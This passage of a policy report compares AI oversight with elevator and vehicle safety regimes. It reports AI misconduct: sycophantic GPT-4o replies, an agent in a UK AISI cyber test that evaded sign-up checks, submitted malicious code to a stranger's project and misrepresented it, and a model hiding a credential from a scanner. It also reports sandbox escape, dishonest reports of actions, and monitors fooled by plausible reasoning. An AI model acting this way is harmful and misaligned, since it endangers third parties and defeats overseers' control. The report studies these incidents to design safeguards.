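A separate federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), handles vehicle defects. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, then notify the vehicles' owners and provide a free remedy. If it refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. When the defect is in the software, the remedy is usually an update, and the recalled cars don't go back to a factory.

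Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed this pattern. Two of its cars in Phoenix had hit the same pickup truck minutes apart because the software misjudged how the truck would move while being towed. Waymo wrote a fix, installed it across the fleet over the next few weeks, and filed the recall afterward. A software fault is in every car at once, unlike a worn elevator door lock, which endangers only the passengers of one elevator. But Waymo can also repair every car without having to persuade thousands of owners to install the fix, because it runs its own fleet.

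A company can issue a recall before it has a fix. Waymo later issued two recalls on the same day, and one of them still had no remedy at the end of November 2026, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Recalled vehicles can generally stay on the road while the company works on a fix. If the fault is dangerous enough, someone needs the power to restrict the cars in the meantime. In California, the DMV has that power.

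NHTSA does not approve each update in advance. Many other countries apply UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, which requires makers to control software updates as a condition of selling a vehicle type. Before approval, the maker must pass an audit of its software update management system, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*. Whenever officials ask, the maker has to show them which version each type of vehicle is running and whether a given update changes anything that the approval covers.

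The approved functions carry an identification number that officials can read from the vehicle. The testing company UL gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. The maker would label the steering software "RX79" followed by a version code. The maker must also protect updates against tampering and be able to restore the previous version if an update fails or is interrupted.

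An AI code could adopt the version number almost unchanged. An inspector visiting a shop that uses a refund agent needs to know whether the agent's model, instructions and spending limit are the ones that passed the last test. The inspector could check this in seconds if the agent had a version number that changed whenever any of them did. But shops often rent their models from developers, who would have to report every change, including those they consider minor.

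However, auditing the update process does not make each update safe. A maker could keep perfect records of a version that drives into construction zones. Regulation 156 helps officials find out which version is running and roll it back, but somebody still has to test how it drives.

### Why permits work better here than for most AI

Both kinds of software have a bounded task. Fibresolve answers one question about one kind of scan, so the FDA and Imvaria could agree on a test before the new version existed. Driving is far more varied but still one activity, with traffic laws and a known way to fail. A refund agent's task is only partly bounded. An inspector can check whether it paid the right refunds, but it also writes free text to customers and could make promises that no test covered.

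The harm is also measurable, at least in principle. A later biopsy can show that a diagnosis was wrong, and a crash leaves damage, a location and usually a report. Waymo's mileage provides a count of uses, which AI incident reports lack. But FDA's trouble with gradual decline shows that being able to measure harm helps little unless someone is required to do so after release.

Responsibility is also unusually concentrated in these two cases. Waymo writes the driving software, runs the cars and holds the permits, so the DMV knew which company to order off the freeway. Imvaria runs its software in the cloud, where hospitals send their scans, so it can replace version 1 for all of them itself. By contrast, the developer, the shop and sometimes a software vendor share control of a refund agent, so an order to fix it could leave each waiting for the others. A certificate would have to name one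 of them as responsible, most plausibly the shop, and give it a right to information from the rest.

Finally, the regulator can restrict where a product is used or what it is used for. A freeway has clear entrances, and Waymo can program its cars to avoid them. Restrictions on what a product is used for are easier to evade. Imvaria's software can reject a scan whose slices are too thick, but it cannot detect whether a hurried doctor treats "Inconclusive" as a clean result.

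A regulator without this power would have to either tolerate the construction-zone problem or shut down half a million rides a week. Officials tend to hesitate over that choice, because a total shutdown is expensive and hard to justify for a fault that affects a small part of the service.

Restrictions on a refund agent could work in much the same way. After a run of wrongful payments, an authority could cut off the agent's access to the refund function but let it keep answering questions about deliveries. The limit would be clear because the refund function is a separate tool outside the model. General-purpose chatbots have few such boundaries. A user can ask for a recipe and then for advice about chest pain in the same conversation, and a developer told to stop the medical advice would have to rely on the model or a filter to detect it.

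## A chatbot update that passed its tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI needs no permit to change ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well in the company's tests, but by April 27 OpenAI could see that the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It withdrew the update the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

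### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, describes how the company makes such an update. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

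The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the candid answer scores 7.0 overall and the flattering one 5.8. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.6 to 6.0, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

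Training may not have been the only cause. OpenAI also places a system message, a set of instructions for the model, ahead of every ChatGPT conversation. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the system message used at launch "had unintended behavior effects." That message instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI's fuller account mentions the system message only as part of the fix, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed.

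### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI checked the update in four ways:

- **Offline evaluations**, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. OpenAI had some tests for deception too, but it used them mainly to track progress and not to block a launch.
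- **A trial with a small number of users**, known as an A/B test, suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Hands-on testing by experts** produced the only warning. Some testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had instructed the model in its guidelines to avoid it. A rival had a test for sycophancy by 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

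OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees also told the investigation's reporters that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, the company had a much clearer warning than its account suggests.

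OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over the misgivings of a few experts, and later called this "the wrong call." A bigger user trial would probably not have helped. Participants preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it each day, so adding more of them would only have given a more precise measure of how much people enjoy flattery. An outside inspector using the same tests would also have passed the update.

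### Six days in April

The two OpenAI accounts and the press reports give this sequence:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
- **Friday, April 25:** The release was complete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced improvements in "both intelligence and personality."
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Users complained, and OpenAI watched the early data. On Sunday Altman conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* recounts. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system message to reduce the problem.
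- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI started returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday, April 29:** OpenAI published its first explanation. The second followed on May 2.

Some replies were merely silly. When a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." Other replies could have done harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, the reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

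The late-March release that OpenAI restored was not a safe baseline either. Altman had just criticized it, along with other recent updates, but OpenAI chose it because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was live for only a few days and can't explain most of these cases, so they are a reason to doubt that an authority could fix such a problem just by ordering a company to restore its previous version.

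### What OpenAI did differently afterward

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle changes. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good.

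There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through. In September 2026 it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become worse on deception and on asking for authorization. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. In early 2025, a poor result on deception would probably not have stopped a launch. But OpenAI still writes the tests and decides what counts as failing, and the public rarely hears about a launch that went ahead over internal objections.

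### Claude Code gets worse while the model stays the same

A year later, Anthropic had a similar problem without retraining anything. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, complained that the quality of its work had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

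| Change | Reason | What went wrong | Live for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | Long waits made the program look frozen | Users found the results less intelligent | 34 days |
| Deleting old reasoning once when a user returns after an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful | 15 days |
| An instruction to keep messages short | The new model was wordy | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one test | 4 days |

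The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The instruction about length had passed weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic saw the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests. The changes reached different users at different times, so their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones.

Businesses that used the same models directly through Anthropic's API did not have this problem, so an inspector who tested only the model would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions.

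### Five kinds of change

States decide in advance which changes to an elevator count as alterations and need a new inspection. For AI, examples from 2025 and 2026 suggest that ranking changes by technical size, from a new model down to a reworded instruction, would be an unreliable way to make that decision.

**A newly trained model** is the largest technical change. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model for hundreds of millions of people (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). But a new model doesn't necessarily behave better or worse in every respect. In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, less than two weeks after Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was more capable, but the two scored about the same on an automated assessment of misbehavior such as deception.

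The sycophantic GPT-4o was produced by further training an existing model, and the effects of such training can spread beyond the setting the developer intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. The reward happened to favor metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Goblins then became more common in answers without the personality and in later models, partly because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training data. This habit was harmless, but a harmful one could spread the same way.

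A few words of instruction text can have a large effect. In July 2025 xAI told its chatbot Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." Grok then posted antisemitic comments, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* xAI said a code update had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed too.

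**A new tool or permission** can make a model's mistakes more harmful even if its output stays the same. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, ChatGPT became able on August 25, 2026, to carry out tasks on some websites where the user has signed in, and to start a task when an email arrives. A mistake that used to result in bad advice could now result in a bad booking. Likewise, a shop's refund agent becomes more dangerous if the shop lets it change delivery addresses.

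A safeguard setting can separate a public product from a restricted one. Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5, which only approved organizations can use, are the same model. In Fable 5, filters pass requests about subjects such as cyberattacks to a weaker model. The filters act in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic planned to narrow them after launch because they also catch harmless requests. If it narrowed them too far, the public would in effect have Mythos 5, even though the model had not been retrained.

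A closed list of these kinds of alteration would have missed two of the three Claude Code faults. One was a default setting for reasoning time, and the other was a bug in how the software stored a conversation.

A better definition would treat any change to a deployed system that could affect its outputs or actions as an alteration, unless the authority has accepted in advance both that type of change and the tests it must pass. Moving an identical system to a new server would count as maintenance. The company would have to show that a change is harmless, regardless of its technical size.

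A broad definition of "alteration" has the drawback of covering almost every change, including a corrected typo in a refund policy. An authority could instead require a new inspection only when test scores move by more than a set amount, but that rule would not have required one for GPT-4o's April update, because the scores looked fine. The broad definition is safer, provided inspectors can keep up with the number of changes.

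### How often leading models changed in 2026

The website endoflife.date, which accepts corrections from the public, lists the models that developers offer to other businesses. Its dates for OpenAI's main models and for Anthropic's most capable generally available ones are as follows:

| OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 23 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 16 |
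| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 9 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Claude Fable 5, June 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 1 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9 |

The average gap was about nine weeks for OpenAI and eight for Anthropic, and the shortest was 12 days. These dates leave out changes that kept the old name. OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 23 days after its launch, in ChatGPT and for businesses that build on it, according to release notes copied by tech234a in *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring*.

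A shop doesn't have to adopt every new model, because developers usually keep older ones available for months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and set its retirement for January 2027, about 14 months later. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice of a retirement, and OpenAI generally gives six months for its main models. A shop could therefore have a replacement inspected before the old model is retired, if an inspector is available. People who use ChatGPT itself have less choice, because OpenAI changes the default for everyone.

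### How much of the time a certificate would be valid

Suppose an update voids the certificate every *T* weeks, a new inspection takes *L* weeks, and the system keeps running during the inspection. The certificate is then valid (*T* − *L*)/*T* of the time. With an update every six weeks and a four-week inspection, it is valid one third of the time.

A pre-approved change plan, like the ones the FDA accepts for medical software, would raise that share. If the plan covers four updates in five, only every fifth update voids the certificate. The interval between those updates is then 30 weeks, and the share rises to 26/30, or 87%.

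These figures assume that updates come at regular intervals, that inspectors start at once and that every version passes. A two-week waiting list would reduce the one third to zero, since the next update would arrive just as the inspection ended. If updates instead came at random at the same average rate, with no waiting list, and each one restarted the inspection, the share would rise from one third to about 51% (e^(−4/6)), because several updates would sometimes fall within a single lapse.

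Six weeks is also an assumption, chosen to allow for some changes between major models. A business that switched to each new model in the table on its release day and changed nothing else would have had a valid certificate about 55% of the time with either developer.

If an inspection took one week instead of four, the share would be 5/6, or 83%, without a plan, which is close to the 87% with one. Faster inspection may be the better choice, because a plan raises the share partly by exempting some updates from inspection. OpenAI expected the April 2025 release to be "a fairly subtle update." A plan that covered routine personality changes might well have included it, and that weekend would then count as certified time in the 87%.

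The share also gives little information about when the danger occurs. OpenAI released and withdrew the faulty version of GPT-4o within about five days. A four-week inspection that began on April 24 would have ended on May 22, more than three weeks after OpenAI withdrew the update.

### Holding updates until they pass

An authority could close the gap by forbidding a company to release an update until it passes inspection. The old version would keep running with a valid certificate, so coverage would be 100%. But every improvement, including improvements in safety, would arrive four weeks late.

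The harm from such a delay can be large. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than the model it replaced on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, according to Chowdhry's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Instant As New Default Model*. If an advice service made 1,000 such errors a week with the old model, and the same reduction held in practice, a four-week wait would mean 2,100 additional errors. Similarly, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less likely than GPT-4o to validate delusions, so a month's delay would have left vulnerable people with the more sycophantic model for longer.

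An exemption for safety fixes would be hard to enforce, because a company can describe nearly any update as a fix and may sincerely believe it is one. Altman presented the April update as an improvement. An exemption for changes that clearly reduce what the system can do would be easier to enforce. Under it, a company could switch off a tool, lower a spending limit or return to a version that still has a valid certificate, and report the change afterward.

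That exemption would have allowed OpenAI's rollback on Monday if the March version had been certified. It would not have covered the new system message on Sunday night, because a rewritten instruction can make a model worse, as Anthropic found with its limit on message length. For such urgent changes, the authority could let the company act immediately, provided an inspector tests the new text within days and the company can restore the old text at once.

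## Growing capability and the limits of a fixed test

Requiring every update to pass inspection before release helps only if the inspection covers what the new version can do. This is easy for an elevator because every car has a rated load and speed, and testing the brake at those limits covers the conditions it will face in ordinary use. A general-purpose model has no such limits. The same model can draft a refund email or find a flaw in a bank's software, and not even the company that trained it has a complete list of its abilities.

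Illinois's audit law covers models based on how much computing went into training them. This measures the effort of building a model, but later training or better tools can make the model more capable with little extra computing. Test scores measure ability more directly, but they go out of date quickly. The deployed system's permissions are the closest equivalent to an elevator's rated load. If a shop's refund agent can move money only through the refund function, that stays true however capable its model becomes.

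### Elevator speeds and test scores

New York City limited elevators to 700 feet per minute in 1911, and by 1970 elevators were running at 1,800. Engineers could calculate what the increase required. The safety brake has to absorb the energy of the moving car, which grows with the square of its speed (½*mv*²). A car at 1,800 feet per minute has about 6.6 times as much energy as the same car at 700.

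AI test scores can rise much faster. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning by having the solver work out a rule from a few examples. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored about 5%. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The two models were about seven months apart, compared with three years between editions of the elevator code.

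No formula like ½*mv*² shows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its score on a puzzle benchmark rises from 5% to 87.5%. It may be no more dangerous, since solving puzzles is harmless in itself. But once every model scores close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. An inspector would have to keep replacing such tests, whereas an elevator's load test stays useful as long as the rated load stays the same. As scores rise, old inspection results also become a poorer guide to new models. If a model passes in May because it is unable to do something harmful, its successor in December may well be able to do it.

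### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured the hacking ability of several of them with an exercise in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Some of the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution.

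In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the worst run unfolded:

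1. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network used software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project whose developer had nothing to do with the test.
2. It got around GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account, submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the developer to urge approval.
3. Another programmer warned that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake," appeared to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again.
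4. The project never accepted the code. The agent continued until it reached its limit on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

The unauthorized actions began on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed them on July 28, when general monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but it conceded that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier."

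The rate of nine runs in 43, or 21%, would be a misleading estimate for ordinary use, because the public cannot use Mythos 5 with its filters off and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The faulty instructions probably also pushed some agents toward forbidden routes, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. Testing with the filters off is still useful because it shows what the model would do if they failed, just as inspectors test an elevator's safety brake because the ropes might fail.

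The test itself was also a hazard because it reached strangers on the internet, whereas a botched elevator inspection endangers only the people in one building. AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. This makes tests somewhat less realistic, because an agent in a sealed network has no real outsiders to deceive.

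### What the replays found

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas," so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, with the whole internet simulated. They also edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real.

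With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. But when the researchers asked it directly in the same circumstances, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, so an inspector who relied on its answers would have passed it.

In a new section of the summary, the researchers then told the agent not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. A ban in the user's own instructions, where such a rule would normally go, might have worked better. But an elevator whose interlock failed three times in 25 would be taken out of service.

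Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. With each developer's models in order of release, the rates were:

| OpenAI | Rate | Anthropic | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
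| | | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

OpenAI's rate rose with each release, while Anthropic's jumped and then fell to nearly zero. A certificate for any of these models would therefore have been a poor guide to its successor.

The zero rates for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 also have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. The rates of its two successors are consistent with that. An inspection report would need to record whether a model passed because it declined to do harm or because it was unable to.

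Even a failure rate of zero depends on where the test begins. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 exercises, but it frequently continued the attack when the researchers placed it in the middle of Mythos 5's run. An AI agent that takes over a half-finished task from another agent could easily be in a similar position.

Models sometimes recognize a test, and a model that behaves well only during tests would pass inspection and still be unsafe in use. AISI therefore could not attribute the fall in Anthropic's rates to better training, though Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because that model usually treated the simulation as fake.

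### Safety margins

Elevator ropes are much stronger than their load requires, and the code sets the minimum margin as a number. Six ropes that each break at 10,000 pounds and together carry 6,000 pounds have a safety factor of 60,000 ÷ 6,000, or 10. The margin covers wear, poor workmanship, and errors that nobody has found yet, as the weak rope fastenings were until California's testers discovered them a century ago.

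Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses similar language about the filters that block help with cyberattacks. Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin," so the filters also block some harmless and borderline requests. This precaution is sensible, but the margin isn't a multiple of a measured limit. Engineers can measure the force that breaks a rope, but nobody can measure a filter's breaking point that way, because it depends on the skill of whoever is trying to get past it.

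### Stops that do not depend on the model

Otis's brake held the platform without any help from the machinery that drove it. An AI agent can have parts that work independently of its model too, though each has gaps:

| Safeguard | What it would stop | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Actions for which the agent has no tool or password | Misuse of the tools it does have |
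| Spending cap | Payments above the cap | False promises, leaked data |
| Isolation from the internet | Messages to outsiders and attacks on their systems | Damage inside the isolated network |
| Order to halt | Further output from the model | Anything the agent did before the order |

Permission limits work best when they remove an ability altogether, because an agent can work around a control that has to recognize forbidden actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to access other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected a login credential in the code. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran, which would have been useless if it had never had a working credential.

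A spending cap has to cover the total as well as each payment. A refund agent with a limit of $50 per refund can still lose $50,000 by approving a thousand bad ones. The same applies to limits on how much work an agent may do. In AISI's worst run, the token limit finally stopped Mythos 5 without anyone having to recognize that the agent was misbehaving. The stop came very late because the limit was meant to bound the length of the run.

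**Isolation from the internet** would have prevented the attack on GitHub, but it fails if it is set up incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search of the records. A capable model may also find its own way out. In another case OpenAI describes, a model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. An elevator's controller does not search for ways around the brake, so engineers can rely on a barrier that would be too weak for an AI agent. A shop can't isolate its refund agent anyway, since customers have to reach it.

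The order to halt is the closest thing to an emergency stop button. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI described a system in November 2026 that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

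The 35 seconds are counted from when the instruction is given. AISI took up to an hour to end its runs after the alert, but the misconduct had begun about three days before the alert. A faster switch would have shortened the roughly seventy hours of misconduct by less than an hour. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, and one agent had already posted instructions that later agents found and used.

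How soon anyone gives the order depends on monitoring, which can take a lot of compute. The Next Web reported OpenAI's figure in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A monitor that relies on the model's stated reasoning is also less independent than it looks. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions appear justified. An elevator brake would have the same weakness if it took its speed reading from the controller. The speed governor avoids this by measuring the car's speed directly, and an AI monitor could likewise check what an agent sent, spent and changed.

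### Tests triggered by capability

After pausing the model that had escaped its isolated environment, OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." One remedy is to require a new inspection when a model becomes more capable, as well as on a set date or after an alteration. Developers already set capability thresholds for themselves. A model passes Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the first and fell short of the second, with some uncertainty.

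A threshold can take effect before release, when a certificate would not yet exist. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed part of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model might have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, and to an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because both contributed, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have slowed training because of the threshold alone.

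However, capability thresholds don't measure how a model uses its abilities. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in Anthropic's hacking tests, so a hacking threshold wouldn't distinguish between them. In AISI's simulations, one attacked outsiders in 60% of runs and the other in 0.3%. Inspectors would need to test both capability and behavior. Developers can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic changed those for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). It may have had good reasons for both changes, but an elevator's owner can't revise its rated load, and the authority would need the same control over AI thresholds.

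The Institute for Security and Technology wants to rely less on any test before release. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, it points out that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behavior appeared only afterward. The institute favors releasing models in stages, with live monitoring and authorization that has to be renewed. Such authorization would be similar to an elevator certificate, except that renewal would depend on how the system had behaved in use.

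### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. A safety case for the refund agent might include the claim that the shop cannot lose more than $2,000 a day. The evidence would be a daily cap outside the model and records of tests in which the cap held. The argument would also depend on the agent having no other way to move money. If the shop later let the agent issue gift cards, anyone reading the case could see which assumption had failed. They could not see this from a list of test scores, and an inspector who repeated last year's tests might find nothing wrong.

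Other safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any major reinforcement learning run continues. But it treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is arranged much like a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models, meaning those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. It is supported partly by the fact that earlier Anthropic models have not shown severe hidden problems. AISI's results make that kind of evidence look weaker, since the attack rate went from 8% to 60% and then to 1% over three Claude releases. The attacks are a different problem from the one the claim addresses, but they show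 how much behavior can change between versions. The hardest claim to support is that Anthropic has considered the right threats, because no test can show that a list of dangers is complete. Even AISI, which employs specialists in this field, did not anticipate how far its agents would go.

Anthropic did revise the report's conclusions in response to evidence, raising its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the summer's incidents. An elevator certificate can't show a change in the degree of risk, since a car either passes or fails. But a developer writes its own safety case and wants a favorable conclusion, so the document is of little use unless a skeptical outsider has the access and expertise to challenge it. Few people can do that, so safety cases seem practical only for a handful of frontier developers. Thousands of shops would have to use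 a short standard version with a few blanks to fill in.

### An agreed limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change as confidence in safety improved. The argument for a shared rule is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

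OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability is one in eight, the perplexity is 8. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum permitted perplexity. The measure takes little compute and produces a single number. It also can't saturate as a set of puzzles can, because there is no fixed list of questions for a model to finish.

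But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a perplexity limit might push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A company close to the limit could also game the measure by leaving certain kinds of text out of training, which would worsen the model's score on that text but might barely affect its other abilities.

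OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, which answers part of the criticism. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how perplexity relates to harm. Limiting an elevator's speed directly limits the energy its brake must absorb, but two models with the same perplexity could behave as differently as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did. Perplexity would be more useful as a trigger for further testing than as the limit itself.

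The proposal also doesn't specify the first threshold or what a company must do to pass it. New York's 1911 speed limit would have achieved little without a specific number, 700 feet per minute. OpenAI wants the first check to be how well people can monitor a model, so the companies would have to agree on how good a monitor must be.

One way to test a monitor is to replay known misconduct and count how much of it the monitor catches. OpenAI did this on a small scale before restoring access to the model it had paused. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. An outside inspector might have disagreed about one of the misses, a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out.

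## A specimen code, applied to one AI agent

A shop's refund agent is much easier to regulate than a frontier model. The harm from its worst ordinary mistake can be measured in dollars, so a committee could write most of the rules for it now. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the bureau that surveyed elevator deaths, is working on voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards for agents, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

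### A private code for agents

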